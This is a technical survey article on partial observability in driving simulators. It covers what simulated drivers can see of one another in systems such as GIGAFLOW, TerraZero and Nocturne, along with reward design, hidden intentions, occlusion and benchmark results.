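# Partial observability in driving simulators: what simulated drivers can see of one another

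## What a simulated driver sees and what is hidden from it

A driving simulator is a program that moves virtual cars, cyclists and pedestrians over a virtual map in small time steps. Carmakers and universities use simulators to train the software that steers automated vehicles, and to test it before it is used in real traffic. Some simulators, such as the widely used CARLA, draw the scene in enough detail to feed a virtual camera. Object-level simulators instead represent a car as a rectangle with a position, a heading and a speed, and a road as a set of line segments. Because they don't draw images, they run very fast. GIGAFLOW, the simulator used in Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues' *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), generates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

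A driving simulator stores the full state of its world, including where every vehicle is going and how hard it is braking. A human driver has only partial information, so designers must decide which parts of that state each simulated driver receives. Most provide the position, heading and speed of nearby road users, often with their size, and withhold their goals, accelerations and driving style. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) is a recent example. Drivers in this setting have partial observability, meaning that they act on incomplete or inexact information about the state of the scene.

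### How a simulated driver learns, and who drives the other cars

*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes one step of a simulation in three stages. An observation model turns the traffic situation into numbers for each road user. A behaviour model turns those numbers into an action, which for a car means an acceleration and a steering angle. A simple motion model then carries out the action. The cycle often repeats ten times per simulated second.

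The behaviour model is usually a neural network, and researchers call it a policy: a function that turns an observation into a driving action. In reinforcement learning nobody shows the policy how to drive. The designers write a reward, a number that the program pays out as the car goes along, and the policy improves by trial and error. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use about the barest reward possible: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, 0 otherwise. Training alternates between driving, while the program records each observation $o$, action $a$ and reward, and adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$:

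$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} A_k \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k)$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the adjustment, $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ on observation $o$, $M$ is the number of recorded samples and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The advantage $A_k$ measures how much better the action in sample $k$ was than the policy's average choice in that situation. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A policy of this form depends on the observation rather than the true state of the scene, so it gives each action the same probability in any two situations that produce the same observation.

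In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control all or most of the road users. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that this is useful because the other drivers improve along with the learner, so training gets harder automatically. Their training runs cover 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Designers can make the copies behave differently by giving each one a set of extra numbers, called its conditioning, that determines its driving style, vehicle and reward weights. The other drivers cannot see these numbers.

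Traffic can also come from sources that involve no learning. In log replay, the other road users repeat movements that a sensor-equipped car recorded on real roads, and they do not react to anything. Their behaviour is authentic until the car under test does something the recorded car did not. After that, as Cornelisse and colleagues note, a replayed car may drive into it from behind. Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Nocturne*, that vehicles in such data appear and disappear because the recording car lost sight of them.

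The other common source is a formula. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published in 2000, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle in front and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

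The constants describe the driver: $v_0$ is the desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable rate of braking, $s_0$ the gap kept in standing traffic and $T$ the time the driver likes to stay behind the car ahead. The exponent $\delta$ is usually 4. On an empty road, only the first two terms of the acceleration matter, and the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. The last term brakes the car when the actual gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead falls well short of the desired gap $s^*$. Since $s^*$ grows with the closing speed, the car starts to brake early when it approaches a slower vehicle.

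Unlike a replayed car, a car under this formula reacts to the car in front, but it reacts to little else. Konstantinidis and colleagues object that rule-based models often miss the complexity of real driving. The formula is also an extreme case of partial observability, because its driver knows only three numbers about the world.

### The formal model

The standard way to write all this down is the partially observable stochastic game, in which several agents act at once, each on its own incomplete observation and for its own reward. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by these parts:

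- a set of agents, and a set $S$ of states with a probability distribution over the starting state;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of possible observations $O_i$;
- the probability $P(s', \vec{o} \mid s, \vec{a})$ that the joint action $\vec{a}$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$ and gives the agents the observations $\vec{o}$;
- for each agent, a reward function $R_i(s, \vec{a})$.

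Suppose four cars reach a crossroads without traffic lights at the same moment, one from each side. The state contains each car's position, heading and speed, where its driver wants to go, and how pushy that driver is. The northern driver observes all of its own entries but only the visible part of the others', which excludes their intentions and pushiness. Each of the other three may intend to turn left, go straight on or turn right, so 27 combinations of intentions fit what the northern driver sees, and it has to pick one action that suits them all.

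The four drivers then act simultaneously. If each car chooses from the seven accelerations and thirteen steering angles used in Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen's *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), it has 91 options, and the four together have nearly 69 million joint actions every tenth of a second. Every driver wants to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. Their interests overlap only partly, which is why Cornelisse and colleagues call driving a mixed-motive game.

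*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) splits each driver's state into a physical state, such as position and velocity, and an internal state, made up of the driver's goals, traits and mental picture of the surroundings. The observation function takes only the physical states of all the vehicles as input, so other drivers' internal states can only be inferred from how the cars move.

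A simulated driver cannot see everything at once, so its past observations are useful. In the general definition given in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy acts on the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The policy in *CounterPlay* (2026) acts on a history, while one of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained receives only the current observation. In theory, an agent could compress its history into a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see, and update it as observations arrive. This becomes much harder with several agents. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the agents share no common belief, and that each one's belief has to cover the others' future plans as well as the state of the world. They tested an exact method on a toy problem with two agents and five states. On a machine with two gigabytes of memory, it could plan four steps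 ahead, compared with three for brute force. Nobody solves a crossroads this way, and agents instead learn by trial and error in a simulator.

### What is hidden, and what could reveal it

A simulated driver lacks five kinds of information, and what it would take to get them varies widely.

Of the things hidden from a simulated driver, other drivers' goals matter most at a junction. No sensor measures a destination. Seeing turn signals would help, but the observation lists of the object-level simulators above don't include them, and real drivers forget to use them. A car's goal becomes clear once it turns or goes straight, but often only after the other driver has had to commit.

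Driving style and reward weights are harder to infer. In *CounterPlay*, each driver draws its own preferences for safety, comfort, lane position and target speed at the start of an episode. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) gives each highway driver a private target speed between 0 and 40 m/s and its own acceleration and braking limits. Sensors cannot measure these values either, and other drivers can infer them only in situations where the values affect behavior. A target speed soon becomes apparent on an open road, but a driver who cares little about red lights looks exactly like a careful one while the light is green. Some weights never become apparent in a short encounter, and different sets of weights can produce the same driving.

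Acceleration and vehicle dynamics are physical, so measurement can reveal more about them. Two speed readings a moment apart give an acceleration, and a camera that detected brake lights would show immediately that a car was braking, though not how hard. Where a driver's command is an acceleration, a neighbour chooses its current acceleration at that same instant, and under the formal model nobody can see the choice before it takes effect. In GIGAFLOW the command is a change in acceleration, so a neighbour's acceleration is part of the state, and the designers deliberately hide it.

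A simulated driver may not know the dynamics of even its own car. Sisask and colleagues give each vehicle a random friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, and random multipliers of 0.9 to 1.1 on its steering and acceleration, and tell the policy none of them. Policies trained without the random multipliers made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the steering responds in a more complicated way. A driver with memory could estimate the multipliers by comparing its commands with what the car did. Friction is harder to detect. The lowest coefficient allows a total acceleration of about 6.9 m/s², and the strongest command the policy can give is 4 m/s², so friction has no noticeable effect when the car speeds up or brakes on a straight road, but it does when the car takes a bend too fast.

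The fourth kind of hidden information is whole objects that are out of range or behind something else. Designers choose the range. Cornelisse and colleagues cut off the view at 50 m, Sisask and colleagues at 100 m and GIGAFLOW at 200 m. Two cars approaching each other at 15 m/s apiece would have 1.7, 3.3 and 6.7 seconds before they meet at those distances. Many simulators also cap the number of neighbours in the list. GIGAFLOW reports only the twenty nearest during training, in worlds with up to 150 vehicles, so a queue of cars close by can push a distant but fast one out of the observation. A better sensor can extend the range, but it can't overcome occlusion, the hiding of one object behind another along a line of sight, unless it is placed somewhere else. Occlusion usually ends when one of the vehicles moves, and a driver can end it sooner by creeping forward to look.

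Measurement error is the last kind. Observation noise means random errors or missing entries in the information a driver receives about the scene. Better sensors reduce it, and so does averaging repeated readings. The average of ten independent readings has about a third of the error of a single one. Averaging does not remove a steady bias, however, and it is harder to use on a moving car, whose position changes between readings. Simulators that build their scenes from real recordings inherit such faults. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list among them missing or wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment.

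### Two cars that look the same

A small calculation shows how much one hidden number, the acceleration of the car ahead, can matter. Suppose the ego vehicle, the one whose view is under discussion, follows a single car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h). In one version of the scene, the car ahead holds that speed. In the other, it has the same position and speed, but its driver has just begun to brake hard at 6 m/s², the most that the Nocturne simulator's rules allow.

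| Time since braking began | Speed if cruising | Speed if braking | Distance between the two possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 0 m |
| 0.1 s | 15 m/s | 14.4 m/s | 0.03 m |
| 0.3 s | 15 m/s | 13.2 m/s | 0.27 m |
| 1 s | 15 m/s | 9 m/s | 3 m |
| 2 s | 15 m/s | 3 m/s | 12 m |

At time zero, an observation of positions and speeds is identical in the two versions, so a policy that acts on that observation alone must treat them alike. The Intelligent Driver Model must do the same, because its three inputs are equal. After 0.3 s, the length of one training step in GIGAFLOW, the speeds differ by 1.8 m/s but the positions differ by only 0.27 m. Braking is therefore detectable from speed long before it is detectable from position. But a car cruising at 13.2 m/s would give the same speed reading, so the deceleration of 6 m/s² can be found only by comparing that reading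 with the earlier one.

The delay matters more when the gap is short. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s stops within 18.75 m. If the ego vehicle also drives at 15 m/s and follows 30 m behind, it can stop in time by braking at a steady 2.3 m/s² from the first instant, or at 2.5 m/s² if it starts 0.3 s late. At a gap of 10 m, it needs 3.9 m/s² without delay, 4.6 m/s² after 0.3 s, and 8.2 m/s² after a full second, which requires a lot of grip from the tyres.

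Noise makes the inference slower. If each speed reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the deceleration computed from two readings 0.3 s apart is uncertain by about 2.4 m/s². Taking the readings a second apart reduces the uncertainty to 0.7 m/s² but delays the estimate.

Researchers handle partial observability in different ways. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show drivers how their neighbours move but hide goals and driving style, and rely on a wide variety of simulated drivers to teach the policy caution. Vinitsky and colleagues built Nocturne so that a driver also cannot see anything hidden behind another vehicle, and *Pictura* (2026) renders the scene from each road user's own position. Others prefer to start with privileged information, which is simulator data that a real car's sensors could not supply, and remove it later. One way to do this is distillation,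 which trains a student policy to reproduce the decisions of a better-informed teacher. Still others want the driver to maintain an explicit belief about what it cannot see, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van, and to plan with that belief.

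## The case for hiding intentions and varying the drivers

A simulated driver that received other drivers' intentions during training could come to depend on information it would not have in real traffic. In GIGAFLOW, a team at Apple withholds these intentions from the start and fills the road with widely varied drivers, some of whom behave badly. The team is betting that a policy trained this way becomes cautious without any rule requiring caution.

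### What each driver receives

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give each driver the position, orientation, velocity, length and width of up to twenty neighbours within 200 m, and their elevation, which separates a car on a bridge from one underneath it. They hide the neighbours' goals, accelerations and conditioning, and how each neighbour's vehicle responds to the controls.

A driver knows much more about itself than about other drivers. It observes its own speed, steering angle, acceleration and position in the lane, its reward weights, and the coefficients that determine how strongly its vehicle responds to throttle and steering. It also receives a simplified map. Up to 80 lane points, 40 m apart, show where the roads lead and how far each point is from the driver's next goal, as a navigation app would. Another 80 points, about a metre apart, trace the nearest road edges. Finally, the driver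 observes stop lines and traffic lights.

During training, the program randomly deletes 40% of the road-edge points and 50% of the lane points, leaving each driver with about 48 road-edge points and 40 lane points. This is partly because the full set would not fit in the graphics processors' memory. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add that the gaps imitate sensor noise and stop the policy from memorising its training maps. The deletion affects only the map and does not remove any neighbours from a driver's list.

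Every 0.3 s the driver picks one of twelve commands, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. The strongest braking command lowers forward acceleration by about 4.5 m/s² in one step, and the simulator allows at most 5 m/s² of braking. A neighbour that was cruising at one observation may therefore be braking almost as hard as it can by the next, though its visible speed has dropped by only 0.7 m/s. The policy has no memory to help it detect the change, so it has to leave enough room in advance.

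### How the drivers come to differ

One network controls everybody in GIGAFLOW's training traffic, including cyclists and pedestrians. Most of the differences between drivers come from the reward weights, which the simulator draws at random for each driver at the start of an episode. These are the main ones, with $v$ for the driver's own speed in m/s:

| Event | Reward | Range of the random part |
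|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | must pass within 2 to 12 m of it |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 $v$) | α from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −β | β from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −σ | σ from 0 to 1 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | −κ | κ from 0 to 0.1 |

At 10 m/s, the penalty for a collision ranges from 1 for the most reckless driver to 4 for the most careful. Other weights set the penalties for reversing and for driving against the lane's direction, and whether a driver prefers to keep up to half a metre left or right of the lane's centre. Some drivers are likely to run red lights, and a very few will drive against the traffic.

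Vehicles also vary, from 0.8 to 7 m long and from 0.8 to 3 m wide, so the smallest has roughly the footprint of a pedestrian. Other drivers can see these dimensions, but they can't see the vehicle's response to throttle and steering, which varies between 0.8 and 1.25 times the standard value, or its top speed and maximum acceleration, which vary between 0.67 and 1.5 times the standard. Each driver also has a private route of up to three waypoints and a final destination.

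The traffic lights are also unreliable, so a driver with a green light cannot assume that the crossing road has a red one. Each light has its own random timing, independent of the others at the same junction. The simulator also removes a fifth of the individual lights and a fifth of the groups of lights, switches off all lights in a fifth of the episodes, and sets 5% of the remaining lights to permanent green.

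Finally, some drivers make mistakes that no reward weight would explain. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see any other vehicles, like someone who is distracted or has a blind spot. Up to 10% brake sharply at arbitrary moments and then drive on as before. Between lapses, the ordinary policy controls these drivers, and their observations contain no sign that a lapse is coming, so other drivers cannot predict one from the way they drive.

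Cusumano-Towner and colleagues exclude the records of blinded drivers and drivers forced to brake from the training data. A driver that went blind before a crash would have a record of an empty road followed by a collision, and a policy that learned from it would start to treat empty roads as dangerous. The record of a driver forced to brake would include an action the policy did not choose. The other drivers still encounter these lapses on the road and learn from them. The stated aim is an "attentive, rational, and defensive driver" that can stay safe without other people's cooperation.

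### Why hidden variety leads to caution

Suppose a driver wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. If it waits, it arrives a little later, and this outcome is worth 0.9. If it goes and the other car gives way, the outcome is worth 1. If it goes and the other car does not give way, the two crash and the driver loses $C$. Let $p$ be the probability that the other car does not give way. Going is the better choice only if

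$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - p\,C > 0.9 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{0.1}{1+C}$$

With $C = 1$, the driver should go only if $p$ is below 0.05. With $C = 10$, the limit falls to about 0.009.

Hiding intentions changes the $p$ a driver faces. Suppose 3% of oncoming drivers will not give way and the crash penalty $C$ is 10. A driver that could read intentions would wait for those 3% and go ahead of everybody else, averaging 0.997. A driver that can't tell them apart faces $p = 0.03$ every time. Going would average only 0.67, so it waits for everybody and gets 0.9, about 0.1 less per encounter than if it could read intentions. With $C = 1$, the same driver would go, averaging 0.94, and would crash in 3% of cases. So hidden intentions make a driver careful only if the crash penalty is large enough.

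Varying the drivers matters because it keeps $p$ above zero. If every driver had the same weights and the same network, training could settle on a convention, for instance that the car turning left always waits, and the policy would not learn to allow for a driver who breaks it. In GIGAFLOW, the careful drivers have to allow for reckless ones. This reduces the risk of conventions that human drivers don't share but does not remove it, since one network still controls every car. *SPACeR* (2025), a later self-play system, names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads.

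The values in the example are round numbers, but more realistic ones can be estimated from GIGAFLOW's reward. A reward loses 0.1% of its value for each 0.3 s step of delay. Waiting 10 s for a goal just beyond the junction lowers its value from 1 to 0.967, and a value of 0.9 would correspond to a wait of about half a minute. At 10 m/s, with $C$ between 1 and 4, going is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 1.6% for the most reckless driver and 0.7% for the most careful one. A small bonus for keeping moving makes waiting less attractive and could raise these limits to 2.9% and 1.2%. The penalty in GIGAFLOW never reaches 10, and its maximum is 6, with the highest weight and at the top speed of any vehicle, 30 m/s.

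The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how often other drivers misbehave. A red light lasts at most 10 s in training, so waiting for it reduces a driver's reward by less than 0.06, while the penalty for running it lies between 0 and 1. If the junction is clear, at most about 6% of drivers get a higher reward by running the light. Blind drivers add to the danger. If each were blind for a fifth of the time, 1% of all cars would be blind at any moment, which is above the limit of 0.009 for $C = 10$.

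A cautious driver does not have to wait for every other car, because it can infer intentions from movement. An oncoming car that slows down is more likely to yield, and the driver can observe its speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested this by placing a scripted car near one driven by their policy and changing only the scripted car's behaviour. The policy turned left when the oncoming car yielded and waited when it did not. It also overtook a car that had stopped in the road, and briefly moved into the oncoming lane to escape a car accelerating towards it from behind.

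One of the team's own analyses suggests that GIGAFLOW's drivers vary less than the list of random weights implies. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights, ran the policy with each set in scenes from the nuPlan benchmark, and looked for the weights that best explained the differences between the paths. The top six concerned the preferred position in the lane, the size of the goal area, comfort, and how strictly the driver keeps to its lane and its direction. The collision penalty was not among them. In everyday traffic, the drivers seem to differ mostly in how they use the lane. Their different collision penalties may have a visible effect only in the rare conflicts where the calculation above applies.

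Random weights are also useful after training. Because the policy has learned to drive in every style, its designers can set the ego vehicle's weights to a careful style without retraining the policy. The same network can therefore control both the unruly traffic in training and an ego vehicle that drives safely.

### Scale and benchmark results

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes just under ten days on a single machine. At about $5 per million km, it costs roughly $8,000.

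Most of the driving on those kilometres is uneventful, so the training method discards about 80% of the samples. It keeps those whose outcome was noticeably better or worse than the policy predicted, and a neighbour's unexpected move is an obvious source of such samples. In a smaller comparison, a policy trained without this filter levelled off at a much lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks and failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

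Manoeuvres that depend on other drivers' intentions can need very long training. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the leftmost lane still merged unreliably after 10 billion training steps, but every car succeeded after 100 billion. In another test, road closures force three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights, and the policy managed this reliably only after a trillion steps.

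The trained policy then drove in three outside simulators whose maps and recordings it had never trained on, apart from variants of CARLA's own maps. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Other vehicles | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public test routes | rule-based cars, scripted incidents | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | as above | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | as above | 92 | 83 |
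| nuPlan, Val14 | Intelligent Driver Model, along lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Intelligent Driver Model, along recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 |

These are strong results for a single policy, since most of the earlier scores came from specialists built or trained for each benchmark. On Waymax, the recorded human drivers score at most 99.07. But in nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars once were, and the Intelligent Driver Model then controls their speed. These cars never negotiate, so they have few intentions worth hiding. In CARLA, both GIGAFLOW's policy and the hand-written expert program that set the earlier best score received the exact position of every road user.

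The designers attribute nearly all of the remaining collisions to the benchmarks' own traffic and data.

A separate test measured how closely the policy resembles human drivers. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a model receives 1.1 s of a real recording and must simulate the next 8 s for up to 128 road users. The score measures how probable the real continuation is under the model's simulated ones. GIGAFLOW, which was trained without any human driving data, scored 0.62. Real recordings score 0.72, the best learned model in the comparison 0.66, and a model in which nobody moves 0.50. GIGAFLOW's score is thus slightly more than halfway from that of the motionless model to that of the recordings. It did worst on speed, scoring 0.26 against 0.56 for the recordings. A simple scripted controller moved the pedestrians in GIGAFLOW's place.

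### Three million kilometres between incidents

GIGAFLOW's policy drives an average of 3 million km, or 17.5 years without a break, before it hits something or leaves the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

The policy drove the 3 million km in much calmer conditions than it trained in. For this test, the designers removed the random noise from the vehicle dynamics and gave all 50 drivers in each world the same safety-first weights, including the highest collision penalty. The traffic lights followed CARLA's normal pattern. Drivers made 15 decisions per second instead of about three, could see up to 40 neighbours instead of 20, and perceived every vehicle as 10 cm larger on each side than it was. They still could not see one another's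 goals, but the test left out the reckless driving styles that make hidden intentions dangerous.

The figure therefore shows that careful copies of one policy can share a road almost without accidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that this is valuable for anyone who needs simulated traffic to run for a long time. The figure does not measure how often the policy would crash among the drivers it trained with, let alone among people. It also isn't directly comparable with the human figures, because the simulator records every contact and every departure from the road, and the police do not.

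### Occlusion and the designers' reply

The main objection to GIGAFLOW as a model of partial observability is that nothing in it blocks a driver's view. The driver's list of neighbours includes even a child hidden behind a parked van 15 m ahead. *Pictura* objects more broadly that this kind of self-play assumes perception is a solved problem.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model occlusion explicitly, but they argue that the low cap on neighbours and the 200 m range prepare the policy for limited observability.

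How much the cap hides depends on how crowded the map is. GIGAFLOW's smallest map has 4 km of lanes. If 150 vehicles were spread evenly over it, they would be about 27 m apart, and the nearest twenty would occupy about 530 m of lane. At a crossroads where four four-lane roads meet, that is only 33 m of each road, so the cap would hide some vehicles within the 200 m range. On the largest map, with 40 km of lanes, the nearest twenty would occupy more than 300 m of each road, and the cap would hide nothing within 200 m.

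Even when the cap takes effect, it removes the wrong objects, because it always drops the most distant neighbours first, whereas a parked van can hide someone very close. A GIGAFLOW driver never has to account for someone who might be in a place it can't see, so its training gives it no reason to slow down at a blind corner. The blind 5% don't fill this gap, because they only teach the others that a driver may fail to see them, and the policy learns nothing from the blind drivers' own experience.

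The designers' better evidence comes from the benchmarks, where the policy coped with the occlusions and other faults in the nuPlan and Waymax recordings despite having trained with little noise. This shows some tolerance for missing information. But the scenes last 8 to 14 s and cover driving in general, so a high average score is weak evidence of how the policy handles the rare scenes in which a hidden pedestrian steps out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that a working system will need a much more realistic model of sensing and perception.

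### The experiment that is missing

The argument for hiding goals is plausible, but no published experiment appears to isolate its effect. A direct test would train two policies in the same simulator with the same random drivers, show the neighbours' goals to only one of them, and then run both in traffic where goals are unknown. The test is difficult because the policy trained with goals takes them as input, and a benchmark like nuPlan cannot supply them. The researchers would have to leave that input blank or fill it with a guess, and the result would depend partly on that choice.

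GIGAFLOW's designers came closest to testing the effect of hiding goals, with a series of reduced training runs at about 30% of the full computing budget. Each run left out one or two ingredients: the noise in the dynamics, the random vehicle parameters, the random reward weights, or the driver's knowledge of its own weights. Goals stayed hidden in every run, so the effect of hiding them remains untested. Sisask and colleagues found that transfer to CARLA failed without random steering and acceleration, which supports varying the cars but also leaves the question of goals open.

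*MAPLE* (2026), a method for training complete driving systems, offers a more direct test of varying the drivers. When a single planner controlled both the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic, the trained system scored 82.1 on the Bench2Drive benchmark and completed 62.0% of its routes successfully. With several different planners in the surrounding traffic, the score rose to 83.4 and the success rate to 66.9%. Adding more diverse actions raised them to 85.2 and 67.5%. The gains are modest, they come from a different kind of system, and the experiment did not vary what the drivers could see of each other.

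Variety in the scenes could also explain part of GIGAFLOW's robustness. In Cornelisse and colleagues' runs without human data, policies trained on 10 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 42.8% in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. With 10,000 maps, the rate was 3.2%. GIGAFLOW had only eight maps in 128 distorted versions, but made up for this by randomizing starting positions, goals, traffic lights and drivers. All of these changed together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

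### What later systems keep and change

The most direct successor comes from Applied Intuition, a company that makes software for automated vehicles. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, keep GIGAFLOW's central choice. Neighbours' goals and conditioning remain hidden, and reward weights and vehicle dynamics remain random. Much of the rest is different:

| | GIGAFLOW | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|
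| Neighbours in the observation | up to 20 within 200 m | up to 20 within 50 m |
| Facts about each | position, heading, velocity, size | position, heading, speed, size, type of road user |
| Neighbours' acceleration | hidden | hidden by default, can be switched on |
| The driver's own goal | always visible, with distances along the route | relative position only, and hidden from 30% of vehicles |
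| Time between decisions | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Random vehicle response | 0.8 to 1.25 times standard | 0.5 to 1.5 times standard |
| Penalty for running a red light | random, 0 to 1 | 3 plus 0.1 per m/s for every vehicle |

TerraZero's drivers see a quarter as far as GIGAFLOW's and get a simpler map. Hiding a driver's own goal trains it to follow the road sensibly without a destination, and a flag in the observation marks the goal as missing. The fixed red-light penalty removes one source of hidden variety, since no driver now benefits from running a light the way the 6% above did.

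Wu and colleagues use scripts to control their unpredictable road users. They object that GIGAFLOW's worlds contain only policy-controlled drivers and immobile obstacles, with no construction sites, crashed cars or jaywalkers. TerraZero adds all of these, along with cars that run on the Intelligent Driver Model in a default, assertive or cautious mode and may switch modes during an episode. This is partly meant to stop the policy from settling into symmetrical habits with its own copies.

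How cautious a policy becomes depends on how it values time as well as on what it can see. TerraZero reduces the value of a future reward by 1% for every 0.1 s of delay, so a goal just beyond the junction loses 63% of its value if the car waits 10 s, compared with 3% in GIGAFLOW. With $C = 4$, going would be the better choice whenever $p$ is below about 13%. If the goal is 20 s further on, that limit drops to about 2%, because the goal then counts for so little beside an immediate crash.

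TerraZero's policy is slightly safer than GIGAFLOW's on nuPlan's Val14. It avoids at-fault collisions in 99.0% of cases, compared with 98.4% for GIGAFLOW, and its overall score is 94.19, compared with 93.8. The comparison isn't quite fair, because TerraZero trained on nuPlan's own maps. TerraZero also scores higher on realism, at 0.632 to GIGAFLOW's 0.619, and unlike GIGAFLOW it controls the pedestrians too. The larger gain is on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare situations such as accident sites, roadworks and jaywalking, where TerraZero's policy scored 70.87 and the best earlier planner scored 63.66. GIGAFLOW has no published score on InterPlan. Wu and colleagues attribute this gain to the scripted hazards, which resemble the test scenes.

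The same study gives some support to the view that random drivers and vehicles can replace a large collection of maps. Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different sources, from five synthetic CARLA towns to hundreds of thousands of real scenes, and tested each on all the other sources that contained recordings. Average realism ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731. Policies trained without left-hand traffic drove as well in Singapore as one trained with it.

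The simulator in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* penalises only the driver at fault for a crash, whereas GIGAFLOW penalises every driver involved. The driver at fault is usually the one behind, and both are penalised if neither is clearly behind the other. This rule makes training more stable, but it sets $C$ in the calculation above to zero for a driver hit from behind. That driver has no reason to watch for tailgaters, while GIGAFLOW's policy learned to get out of their way.

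In neither GIGAFLOW nor TerraZero do objects block a driver's view of other objects. TerraZero has an optional noise model that adds noise to a driver's observations and omits some neighbours, but it is off by default. Wu and colleagues name the lack of visual perception as a main limitation of their system.

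## The case for simulating lines of sight and sensor error

GIGAFLOW and TerraZero let simulated drivers observe road users that are hidden behind other objects. Some researchers consider this a serious flaw because a policy learns to use any information that increases its reward, and the position of a hidden pedestrian is very useful. They want the simulator to work out what each driver could see and leave out the rest. Others also add errors to the remaining observations.

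### What a complete list teaches

Suppose a car passes a parked van, and a child steps out from behind it 15 m ahead. The car needs 0.3 s to react and can brake at 5 m/s². From 50 km/h it would need 23.5 m to stop, so it would hit the child at about 33 km/h. It can stop in time only if its speed $v$ satisfies

$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 5} \le 15 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le 10.8 \text{ m/s} \approx 39 \text{ km/h}$$

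A driver trained with a complete list of nearby road users learns to slow down when the list contains a child behind a van and to continue at 50 km/h when it does not. Both choices are correct in the simulator, where a missing entry means that nobody is there. When the same policy controls a real car, whose cameras cannot see behind the van, a missing entry means only that the sensors have found nobody. The policy receives the same input in both cases, so it drives past at 50 km/h even if a child is there.

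If the simulator removes hidden road users from the list, the policy will sometimes collide with someone who was missing from the list just beforehand, which gives it a reason to slow down. As with hidden intentions, how much it slows depends on how often this happens and on the penalty for a crash. The simulator must therefore also include events such as pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, because without them the policy would learn no caution, however accurately the simulator traced lines of sight.

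### Nocturne's view cone

Nocturne, which Vinitsky and colleagues released in 2022, was an early attempt to compute visibility without drawing images. Each driver sees through a cone 80 m long and 120 degrees wide, roughly the range of human binocular vision. The simulator casts rays, which are straight lines from the driver to the corners of each nearby object. The driver sees an object if at least one ray inside the cone reaches it without passing through another road user. Buildings do not block rays. Stop signs in the cone are always visible, on the assumption that they stand high enough to be seen over road users.

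Drivers can also turn their heads. Along with an acceleration and a steering angle, the policy picks one of five head positions, up to about 90 degrees to either side. But a driver with its head turned fully to the left sees nothing straight ahead. The view cone never reaches the 60 degrees or so directly behind the car, and Nocturne has no mirrors.

An average scene contains about 30 vehicles and 16,000 points of road geometry. Nocturne avoids testing all of them by using a spatial index to find the objects near the driver's view cone and casting rays only at those. It could simulate a single driver at more than 2,000 steps per second.

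Vinitsky and colleagues list several ways in which Nocturne's model of sight differs from human sight. People look further than its 80 m limit at high speed, and their useful field of view changes with circumstances. Nocturne is also two-dimensional, so a driver cannot look over the bonnet of the car in front, and a lorry driver cannot see over a small car, though real drivers can.

The simulated drivers were placed in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings made by Waymo's sensor-equipped cars. Each had eight seconds to reach the place where the recorded driver ended up. After three billion steps of self-play, the drivers reached 71.7% of their goals, and 20.3% of them hit another vehicle or a road edge. Drivers trained to copy the recorded humans reached only 25.3% of their goals, and 38.2% collided. Replaying the recordings gives a collision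 rate of 4.9%, so some of the collisions come from the data.

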